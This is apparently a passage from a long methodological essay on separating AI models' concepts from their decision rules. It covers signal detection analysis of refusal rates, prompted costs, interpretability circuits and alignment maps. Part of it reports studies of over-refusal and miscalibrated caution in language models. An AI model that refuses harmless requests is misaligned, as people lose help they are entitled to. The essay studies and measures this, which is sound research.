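Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is 2 and c is 0. Under a new prompt, the model refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2.3% of harmless ones. Since z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2, d′ is still 2, but c has risen to 1. If half the requests are harmful, the share of correct responses has fallen from 84% to 74%. The model has become less willing to refuse but no worse at recognising harm, though someone who looked only at the share of correct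 responses might conclude that it had.

Two refusal rates exactly determine the theory's two unknowns, so it can fit any pair of rates, and a single pair can't test it. Its support comes from experiments with instruments. Ashby and Wenger report that, in thousands of applications, changing the signal's strength has mostly moved d′, and changing the rewards and penalties for each answer has mostly moved the criterion.

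Assigning d′ to the concept map and c to the decision rule also requires an exclusion restriction. The model that refuses 50% and 2.3% has a threshold of 2. A stricter prompt could lower the threshold to 1, which would raise the refusal rates to 84% and 16%. It could also produce the same rates by leaving the threshold alone and raising the evidence of harm, X, by 1 for every request. In the second case, c changes because the concept map assigns more evidence of harm to every request, even though the decision rule is the same. Adding a constant to X multiplies the implied odds of harm by a constant, so this is another form of the exaggerating agent from the previous section.

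Sensitivity can also change while the concepts stay the same. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The training lowered the sensitivity (d′) of their answers by 0.34 on average. But the information that distinguishes the two kinds of text was available inside the models, and much of the change was in how they used it to answer.

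### Which prompts move the criterion

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these formulas to 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompt, which told the model, for example, to answer directly, to refuse harmful requests or to ask for clarification. They wrote each family at three levels of clarity and kept the user requests the same.

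The prompts mainly moved the criterion, c. After allowing for the other factors, prompt family accounted for 29% of the remaining variation in c, but only 8% of that in d′. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, a model with a c of 0.30 would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, while a model with a c of 0.55 would refuse 74% and 4%. Clearer prompts made models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

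System prompts are therefore only an approximate instrument for the criterion, because they also changed sensitivity. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to answer only when the evidence supported it, a small but statistically clear difference. Even if d′ had stayed constant, perceived harm could still have shifted uniformly. The figures for the three proprietary models are rough because they rest on only 28 to 30 requests each.

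The value of d′ also depends on the test set. Many of the harmful requests came from a collection with no harmless counterparts, so a high d′ might reflect a response to blunt wording, as in the earlier refusal example, rather than recognition of harm.

The criterion has a similar weakness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how readily models approve actions in yes-or-no questions, and most models said "yes" less often than the stated rule warranted. According to the paper, the criterion reflects every bias in the response, including a preference for one answer word. An evaluator can detect this preference by swapping the answer words, and it seems to account for most of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models tested for it. The criterion was consistent across types of question within the benchmark, but it had almost exactly zero correlation with the criterion on another benchmark,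 When2Call. A model's measured caution in one test is therefore poor evidence of a general reluctance to act.

Temperature fails the exclusion restriction as an instrument for the criterion, even though it acts only when the model picks its output. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested this on three models in 168,000 trials of judging facts. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also increased measured sensitivity.

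Cacioli also found that the assumption of equal spreads was wrong for all three models. Unequal spreads can make a valid instrument look invalid. Suppose evidence from harmful requests has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while evidence from harmless ones still has a standard deviation of 1. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 changes the refusal rates from 69% and 16% to 50% and 2.3%. The formula for d′ gives 1.5 before the change and 2 after it, although only the threshold has moved. To avoid this mistake, an evaluator can measure refusals at several thresholds and plot z(H) against z(F). With equal spreads, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. In this example the slope would be 0.5, close to the 0.52 to 0.63 that Cacioli found in models trained to follow instructions.

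### Set the costs instead of scaling them

Some instruments meet all three conditions but still don't let us answer the question. The two treatment agents from the previous section both start treating at a true probability of 0.2. The calibrated one does so because it considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, and the exaggerating one because it multiplies the odds of illness by four. An agent treats when the true odds exceed 1/(km), where k is the factor by which it multiplies the odds and m is how bad it considers a miss relative to a false alarm.

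An evaluator might multiply the penalty for a miss by four. This raises m from 4 to 16 for the calibrated agent and from 1 to 4 for the exaggerating one. km becomes 16 for both, so both now start treating at odds of 1 to 16, a probability of 1/17. The change affects only the decision rule, and the evaluator still can't tell which agent it is testing.

Setting the two costs equal does separate the agents. It makes m equal to 1 for both, so the calibrated agent's cut-off rises to 0.5 while the exaggerating agent's stays at 0.2. This works because setting the ratio replaces the unknown m with a known value, whereas scaling a cost only multiplies the unknown product km by a known number.

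The same is true of instruments for beliefs. A test result that triples the odds of illness leads both agents to treat when the probability before the test was above 1/13, so it doesn't distinguish them. Telling the agents the probability does distinguish them, if they accept the figure, because the calibrated agent then treats above 0.2 and the exaggerating agent above 0.5.

Stating how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm works only if the model adopts that ratio. The table shows the cut-offs of agents that use the stated ratio in different ways.

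| Agent | What it does with the stated ratio | No ratio stated | Stated ratio 1 | Stated ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Adopts it | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated | Moves halfway to it (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated | Ignores it | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated | Multiplies its own ratio by it | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Exaggerating | Adopts it | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

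If the evaluator stated only a ratio of 1, the exaggerating agent would look just like a calibrated agent that ignored the instruction. By stating a second ratio, the evaluator can measure how much the agent responds, if at all. When an agent fully adopts the stated costs, quadrupling the ratio divides the odds at its cut-off by four.

The last two rows remain identical at every stated ratio. The calibrated agent in the fourth row takes the instruction as an adjustment to its own values, so the evaluator has scaled the agent's costs when the aim was to set them. Stating the probability as well as the costs could distinguish the two agents. With a stated probability of 0.3 and equal stated costs, the calibrated agent still treats and the exaggerating agent doesn't. But this test works only if the stated probability changes the agent's belief and nothing else.

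Models can adjust too little or too much to what a prompt states. Laubrock also gave the models a *base rate*, the share of texts written by an AI. If the stated share rises from 50% to 80%, an ideal judge quadruples its odds that any given text is by an AI. The base models shifted their judgments less than the stated change warranted, while most of the models with assistant training shifted theirs more.

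### Changing costs and probabilities by prompt

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried instruments for both parts, using the four models and four medical tasks from their tests of reported probabilities. They again asked for probabilities and decisions separately, then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions, given the reported probabilities.

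The researchers used the same formula for noisy choice as Buchanan and Foster, with expected costs in place of utilities. Doubling both the costs and the noise leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the choices identify only the ratios of costs. They estimated the costs of a miss and of deferring (declining to decide), each relative to the cost of a false alarm.

Asking the models for their costs was no substitute for estimating them. The stated costs for a task correctly predicted between 24% and 58% of a model's decisions, depending on the model, while the estimated costs predicted between 61% and 82%. The comparison favours the estimates because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Still, 24% is worse than picking one of three actions at random, which would match about a third of the time.

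The researchers then stated various costs in the prompt and estimated the models' costs again. The estimates usually moved towards the stated values, but a minority moved away from them. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the stated values most often, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell short most often, Llama 4 Scout overshot most often, and DeepSeek R1 moved in the wrong direction most often.

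Yamin and colleagues tested whether the prompts worked only by changing the models' costs. Holding the reported probabilities fixed, they predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of a model's decisions, measured by the stated costs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions when they assumed the model fully adopted the stated costs, and 0.91 when they used costs estimated from the prompted decisions. They conclude that the prompts mostly worked by shifting the models' costs, though not always to the stated values.

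That conclusion is plausible, but the second correlation supports it less than it seems to. The researchers estimated the adopted costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting. If a prompt had made a model exaggerate every patient's risk, they would have mistaken the change for a higher cost of missing an illness. The option to defer doesn't prevent this, because it provides only two cut-offs, one between ruling out and deferring and one between deferring and diagnosing. Those aren't enough to determine two cost ratios and an exaggeration factor.

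A more direct check is to include the costs in the question and ask the model for the probability. If costs affect only the decision rule, the probability it gives should stay the same apart from ordinary variation.

| Model | Typical difference when repeating the question | Typical difference when the question includes costs | Median change in the estimated cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm |
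|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The last column shows how much the estimated ratio changed when the researchers used the second set of probabilities instead of the first. For GPT-5, the stated costs moved the reported probabilities only slightly more than chance did, so the exclusion restriction is a fair approximation. The approximation is doubtful for DeepSeek R1 and worse for Llama 4 Scout. Random shifts in the reported probabilities mostly add noise, but if a model reports higher probabilities of illness whenever the stated cost of a miss is high, researchers will mistake its changed beliefs for changed costs.

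Yamin and colleagues also added random errors to the reported probabilities. Errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the estimated cost ratios by at most 2.5%. This suggests that the estimates are robust to random noise, but it doesn't show that they are robust to consistent exaggeration, like that of the exaggerating treatment agent.

Stating probabilities was a much less selective instrument. When the researchers told the models the true probability of illness and predicted the benefits by assuming that the models' costs stayed the same, the predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. The models deferred less when given a probability, as if their cost of deferring had risen.

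In the most telling test, the researchers gave each model the probability it had itself reported for the same patient. If the model was already basing its decisions on that number, repeating it should have had no effect, but the estimated cost ratios changed substantially. Either the prompt altered the decision rule, or the model had not been acting on the probability it reported. The researchers favour the first explanation, but the decisions alone can't exclude the second. In both cases, the baseline probabilities and costs don't describe how the model decides once someone supplies a number.

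Evaluators can use this design more widely to test an instrument for beliefs before relying on it. They can state a belief that the model already seems to hold and check that its behaviour stays the same.

### When an incentive has no effect

An evaluator might want to use a model's preferences as an instrument, for example by offering it something it values in return for a better answer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this works in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or enacting different policies, and fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting.

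The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents, supposedly for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

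The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. An instrument for effort must change effort, and the incentive fails this condition.

This null result could mean that the models can't write better or that the judges can't tell which entry is better. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both by changing other parts of the prompt. Urging the model to do its best produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, with a clear benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better entry 61.2% of the time. Entries written when the sponsor would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written without a sponsor, so the models did not ignore the stated consequences.

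The experiment shows that an evaluator can't measure a model's values in one task and assume that they operate in another, so the evaluator has to check the instrument's effect in the task where it will be used. It doesn't show that the models lack preferences. A model might not believe in the sponsor, or might think that extra effort would hardly change its chance of winning. A preference can also guide choices between outcomes without affecting how well the model writes.

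### How perception and decision mimic each other

Signal detection theory has a single dimension of evidence, but many judgments depend on several. In 1986, Gregory Ashby and James Townsend extended it to such cases in what they called *general recognition theory*. Psychologists use it to find out, for example, whether the expression on a face affects how people perceive its identity, or only how they decide whose face it is. The theory's history gives reason to doubt that a richer model will separate concepts from rules by itself.

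Suppose a language model sorts requests as harmful or harmless and as technical or plain. Each request gives it two pieces of evidence, x for harm and y for technical language, each with random variation. The theory distinguishes three ways in which the two dimensions can be independent:

- *Perceptual separability*: the distribution of x doesn't depend on whether the request is technical.
- *Perceptual independence*: among requests of one kind, x and y are unrelated.
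- *Decisional separability*: the model decides whether a request is harmful by comparing x with a fixed threshold, whatever y is.

Suppose a model perceives harm equally well in both kinds of language but requires more evidence when the language is technical. It calls a request harmful if x − y/2 > 1, and technical if y > 1. A rival model replaces x with x − y/2, leaves y unchanged, and calls a request harmful if the new x exceeds 1. The table gives the average evidence for each kind of request. In the original model, x and y have standard deviations of 1 and are uncorrelated.

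| Request | Original model's average (x, y) | Rival's average (x, y) | How often both call it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 19% |
| Harmful, plain | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 81% |
| Harmless, technical | 0, 2 | −1, 2 | 4% |
| Harmful, technical | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 50% |

The original model satisfies perceptual separability and independence but not decisional separability. Of these, the rival satisfies only decisional separability. Its threshold is fixed, but it perceives less harm in technical requests, and its two kinds of evidence are correlated. The rival needs to learn to recognise harm in technical language, while the original needs a different rule. A simple signal detection analysis would find the same d′ for plain and technical requests and a higher c for technical ones, which would wrongly suggest a difference in the rival's rule.

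Noah Silbert and Robin Thomas proved in 2013 that such a rival always exists in the standard design, which has two levels of each dimension, normally distributed evidence and straight boundaries between responses. *Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences* (Silbert and Thomas, 2016) restates the proof in two steps. The first step rotates the space of evidence until one boundary lies along an axis, and the second slants the space until the other boundary is at right angles to the first. Both steps are reversible, so together they are the invertible recoding used earlier to build rivals, and every response keeps its probability. Decisional separability is therefore untestable in this design.

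Mimicry in the opposite direction is more limited. Thomas and Silbert (2014), in *Technical clarification to Silbert and Thomas (2013)*, corrected the part of their theorem about models whose rule is separable but whose average evidence on one dimension shifts with the level of the other. A model with separable perception can mimic these models only if the evidence has the same spread and correlation for every kind of stimulus. The rival in the table meets that condition, but it would not if harmful technical requests had produced more variable evidence than the others. So the data can sometimes establish an interaction in perception, but in this design they can never establish one in the rule.

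### Different people as an instrument

In *General recognition theory with individual differences*, Soto, Vucovich and colleagues (2014) proposed a repair that works like an instrument. They fit one model to many participants and assume that everyone shares the same perceptual distributions, apart from how much attention each person pays to each dimension, but can have different decision boundaries. A recoding that straightens one person's boundaries will generally leave someone else's slanted, so a rival model in which everyone's decisions are separable no longer fits.

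Pooling participants also helps because one participant's responses to four stimuli provide 12 independent numbers, too few to determine the full model's 20 unknowns. N participants provide 12N numbers for 16 + 6N unknowns, so three participants can be enough.

Soto and colleagues applied the model to people who identified four faces, made from two identities and two expressions. They found that expression affected how people perceived identity, but identity didn't affect how they perceived expression. They also found interactions in the participants' decisions, which earlier studies may have mistaken for interactions in perception.

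Silbert and Thomas replied that the repair depends entirely on the assumption of shared perception. The mathematics doesn't require the same recoding for everyone. If each participant gets their own recoding, all of them can have separable decisions and the model fits exactly as well, but their perceptions then differ. Choosing between the two accounts requires a different kind of evidence.

They also doubted that people share their perceptions, citing studies in which the correlations between perceived dimensions varied a lot from person to person. That evidence is partly circular because, according to Soto and colleagues, some of those studies assumed separable decisions, which would make a difference in people's decision rules show up as a difference in perception.

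Ashby and Wenger still list the individual-differences model among the solutions, along with three others. Researchers can use dimensions that earlier work has established as basic, such as the width and angle of stripes, so that a recoding would produce implausible dimensions. They can use three or more levels of each dimension, because a recoding can't straighten several boundaries at once unless they are parallel. Or they can use manipulations that affect separable and non-separable decisions differently, such as swapping the response buttons, which disrupts people more when their decisions are not separable. Silbert and Thomas object to using extra levels because boundaries that aren't parallel must cross somewhere, which leaves regions where the responses make no sense. A coherent model therefore has parallel boundaries, which a recoding can straighten.

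Running one language model under several system prompts resembles Soto and colleagues' design, with prompts in place of people. The weights are the same each time, but that doesn't guarantee that the concepts are. A network's internal states depend on the whole input so far, so a system prompt that comes before the request can affect how the model processes every word of that request.

The assumption is better supported when the instruction comes after the request. In the usual architecture, as Laubrock explains, the state at each position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. So a later instruction can't change the states already computed for the request, but it can still change how the model uses them, and it can change any concept the model forms only after reading the instruction.

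Yamin and colleagues put the patient's description before the costs. If their models have the usual architecture, the costs did not affect how the models initially processed the description. The reported probabilities still changed, most of all for Llama 4 Scout, so the change must have arisen after the models had processed the description.

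## Checking whether access to activations removes the ambiguity

An evaluator who can read a model's activations has more evidence than one who sees only its outputs, but the extra evidence helps only if the rival explanations disagree about the activations. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* proves this for brains by writing the probability of the data as a product:

P(choices and measurements) = P(choices) × P(measurements given choices)

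If two structures produce the same choices in every case, the first factor is the same for both, so only the second factor, the distribution of the measurements given those choices, can distinguish them. The proof also assumes that the environment and the measurement noise are the same for both structures, and that the analyst has decided in advance which kinds of encoding to allow.

Even exact activations leave open how the network encodes its concepts, so the paper's conclusion that the measurement problem has no counterpart in artificial agents is too optimistic.

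Of the two treatment agents, the calibrated one believes the true probability of illness, and the exaggerating one multiplies the true odds by four. Suppose an analyst doesn't know which of the two a network is, but has found a unit whose activation rises with the network's belief that the patient is ill.

| What the analyst assumes about the unit | Does its activation distinguish the agents? |
|---|---|
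| It rises with the belief in some unknown way | No. Some rising curve fits each agent |
| It is a constant plus a multiple of the believed probability | Yes. Plotted against the true probability, it is a straight line for the calibrated agent and a curve for the exaggerating one |
| It is a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the believed odds | No. Multiplying the odds by four only adds to the constant |

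The paper covers the kinds of encoding in the first two rows. The third row shows that even with a precise assumption, the analyst may be unable to tell the agents apart without also knowing, for example, which activation stands for even odds. All three rows describe an analyst who has already found the right unit, which is usually the hard part.

### Two ways to search a network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a network's internal computations to work out what algorithm it uses. Some researchers start with a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret what each part does. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that play the role of its intermediate variables.

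A made-up network for XOR illustrates both. It has three internal units, N, P and Q. N counts the 1s in the input, so it holds 0, 1 or 2. P and Q each hold 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if N − 2P − 2Q is greater than 0.5.

To test a circuit, the analyst sets every unit outside it to zero. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output then differs from the whole network's.

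| Units left on | Output for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| N, P and Q | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0% |
| N and P | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0% |
| N and Q | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0% |
| N | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 25% |
| Any combination without N | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50% |

Three circuits are perfect, and choosing the smallest still leaves two.

Interpreting a circuit adds more ambiguity. In the circuit made of N and P, we can read N as "at least one bit is 1" (OR) and P as "both bits are 1" (AND). The output rule could then be "OR is true and AND is false" or "OR and AND differ". These rules give different outputs only when OR is false and AND is true, which no input can produce.

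Researchers who start with an algorithm usually judge it by *interchange-intervention accuracy*. They run the network on a source input and record the activations that are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on a base input, replacing those activations with the recorded ones, and make the same substitution in the algorithm. The accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

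This test can distinguish the two output rules. With Q switched off, 00 as the base and 11 as the source, overwriting P changes it to 1 while N stays at 0, so the circuit computes −2 and outputs 0. "OR is true and AND is false" also gives 0, but "OR and AND differ" gives 1. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the first rule scores 100% for interventions on P and the second scores 94%.

### How many explanations fit a small network

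Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which let them list and test every candidate explanation.

One XOR network contained 85 circuits with no error. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Starting from algorithms didn't remove the ambiguity either. 159 minimal mappings between an algorithm and the network had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, which left both the choice of algorithm and its location in the network ambiguous.

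The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, presumably because larger networks have more spare parts like Q. It fell when the network had to learn more tasks, which fits the one-digit example, where a second task kept the network from treating 0 and 2 as the same digit. A network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST also had competing explanations, so the ambiguity is not limited to Boolean functions.

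These counts overstate the disagreement between explanations. A circuit made of N, P and Q contains the one made of N and P, and an analyst could accept the larger one as the fuller account. Two algorithms can also describe the same computation at different levels of detail. In the circuit made of N and P, an algorithm whose only variable is "do the bits differ?" scores 100% if the analyst overwrites N and P together, and it doesn't contradict the account that uses OR and AND. Interpretations that only swap the meaning of high and low activations would be relabellings of each other.

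Some of the disagreement is real, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits remained even after Méloux and colleagues selected for both accuracy and small size.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

In the made-up network, each unit has a simple meaning. Real networks often spread a concept over many units, and a single unit may respond to several concepts. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables. They overwrite one of the new variables, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network on them.

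An alignment map works like the recoding T that produced rivals earlier, except that the analyst chooses it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, an analyst who may choose any map can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

| Assumption | Why Sutter and colleagues find it reasonable |
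|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite | This is true of text and digital images |
| In every layer, different inputs give different activations | With exact arithmetic, it is almost certain for transformers (the usual architecture of language models) before training |
| In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each output | In practice, language models seem able to produce every output |
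| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order | Modern networks are large |
| The network performs the task correctly | Few people would analyse one that doesn't |

Roughly, the map can run the algorithm itself. Because the activations determine the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate values and store them in the new variables. When the analyst changes one of those values, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm now gives. The network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, since the map needs complete information about the network.

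The theorem doesn't establish whether such a map can be learned from limited data, so they tried to learn one. One task was to name the recipient in a sentence. If a text mentions Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

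With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. Those models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage. In these tests, a perfect score was not evidence that the model used the algorithm.

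Sutter and colleagues got different results with a linear map, which can only form weighted sums of activations. They used rotations and reflections. The map's score was close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's own performance.

### What the linearity assumption does

XOR shows why linearity makes such a difference. A model that stores the bits a and b separately doesn't also store s, the result of comparing them, but for bits

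s = a + b − 2ab

An analyst who is allowed to multiply activations can extract s and claim that the model had already made the comparison. An analyst restricted to linear maps can't make that claim, because no weighted sum of a and b equals s on all four inputs. Linearity is therefore an identifying restriction, and like any other it needs independent support.

Researchers dispute how much support there is for the assumption that networks encode concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite what they regard as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions such a case in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. The lack of known examples is weaker evidence for linearity than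 it may seem, because a search with linear maps can't find non-linear variables and a search with very flexible maps finds variables that aren't there.

Using a linear map reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the name task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

Sutter and colleagues suggest testing whether a map generalises. In one experiment, they trained the non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its score was low. This check is useful because it doesn't assume linear encoding. But the same kind of map had passed an ordinary test on new sentences with familiar names, so the test data have to differ from the training data in a way that exposes memorisation.

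Another experiment shows that a failed search is also hard to interpret. A small network had to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Sutter and colleagues tried to align it with an algorithm that copies the first item and uses the copy to compute the answer. By the theorem, a suitable map should exist, but all their maps scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Further tests suggested that the network did preserve the first item and that the map was too small to use it. A low score may therefore mean that the map is too limited, rather than that the variable is absent.

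### Whether small networks mislead

We can't extrapolate from the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted in a tiny XOR network to any number for a real model. Real models are the ones people need to interpret, and they may be less ambiguous, but the study's results suggest two opposing effects. A large language model has more spare components, which should increase the number of explanations, but it also learns far more tasks, which should reduce it.

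*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures this ambiguity in pretrained language models from three families. The researchers took the groups of neurons that a typical study would report as responsible for an answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This supports part of the objection, since ambiguity varies a lot between cases. However, the true number of alternatives could be higher, because this test can't find any that include neurons outside the group.

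*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to represent a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the search for circuits as a statistical estimator and examines its variance. An analyst can't tell from such instability alone whether the problem is one of estimation, which more data would reduce, or of identification.

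The differences would matter little if all the circuits performed the same computation with different neurons, as one earlier study had found. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so at least some of them perform different computations.

The objection undermines the numbers, but the toy networks are still a useful test of the criteria. If a perfect score on circuit error doesn't single out one explanation when the analyst can check every candidate, it can't be relied on to do so when the analyst has checked only a few.

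### Whether prediction and control are enough

A pragmatist would reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets a developer change it, even if another explanation does both equally well.

This is right for many purposes. Someone who wants a warning when a model is about to produce dangerous instructions needs a detector that works, whether or not its signal is the model's concept of danger. Koopmans made the same concession about forecasting from market data when nothing is about to change.

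The ambiguity matters when someone acts on the explanation. Suppose an analyst of the made-up XOR network identifies the circuit as N and P, and predicts that removing P will make the network answer 1 to the input 11. Without P, the network computes 2 − 2 = 0 and still answers 0, because Q does the same job. Researchers have seen this in language models and call it the *hydra effect*. A developer who deletes the circuit for a dangerous skill could likewise be wrong to expect the skill to disappear. Both expectations assume that a circuit includes all the causal pathways, which Lin and Liu list among the assumptions that such studies leave unstated.

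The circuit of N and P predicts the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly but fails as a guide to controlling it. So "prediction and control" is an incomplete standard until the analyst says which predictions and which changes it covers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which defends a pragmatic view, asks researchers to specify the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will admit, and how they measure error. Once they have done so, which explanation is best is an objective matter, though several may be equally good.

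On that version of pragmatism, identification is still necessary, but only for the answers the analyst needs and not for the whole mechanism.

The reply doesn't help with claims about what the model believes or wants, unless the person making the claim is willing to treat it as shorthand for a set of predictions. The paper similarly argues that anyone who thinks a network really implements one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

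### What more interventions can settle

The same paper gives an example in which further interventions do remove the ambiguity. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit holds 1. Its output always equals X, and either unit is enough to produce it.

| Circuit | Matches ordinary behaviour | Prediction for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Prediction for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
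|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| B only | Yes | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out the correct one, which contains both A and B, and leave a tie between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B. Any other rule that treats the two units alike would also fail to break the tie, because swapping them doesn't change the network. Setting each unit's activation directly rules out every circuit except the one that contains both.

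It is hard to know which interventions to add. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general method for finding the interventions that would expose it.

Interventions also can't make up for an unrestricted alignment map. In the example, everyone agrees that the variables are A and B and disagrees only about which of them matter. The experiments by Sutter and colleagues leave open what the variables are, and a flexible map can adapt to each new intervention the researchers include. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the underlying point that an exact match between an algorithm and a network under interventions survives an invertible recoding of the network, so the match doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

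*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes these problems by their remedies. Analysts need more interventions when several pathways can each produce the behaviour, and they need to restrict the admissible explanations when those are too flexible. An analyst of a language model will often need to do both.

### Comparing a model with a random one

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that was standard at the time found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent test for an interpretability method is to apply it to a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything. If the method scores about as well there, its score on the trained network is little evidence of what that network has learned.

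With B random networks, the test computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely match the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. In a second experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model. Much of the apparent "world model" was already present in the word representations that enter the network, which accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing these representations through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did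 slightly better than the random ones.

The flexible alignment map scores 100% on random models, so its score on a trained model provides no evidence. The linear map does much better on the trained model than on random ones, which is some evidence that training put the order of the names into a form that a linear map can use. A significant difference between trained and random models shows that training had an effect, but other algorithms might pass the same test.

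### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models use the same algorithm, leaving aside which algorithm each uses. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, so each variant should keep its model's interpretation. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model, judging resemblance by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. If the two models share an interpretation, a model should resemble its own variant more only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If a model always resembles its own variant more,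 the score is 0.

They first tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects broad similarity between different algorithms.

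They then turned to the task of naming the recipient, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The match with the earlier studies wasn't perfect, since two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.
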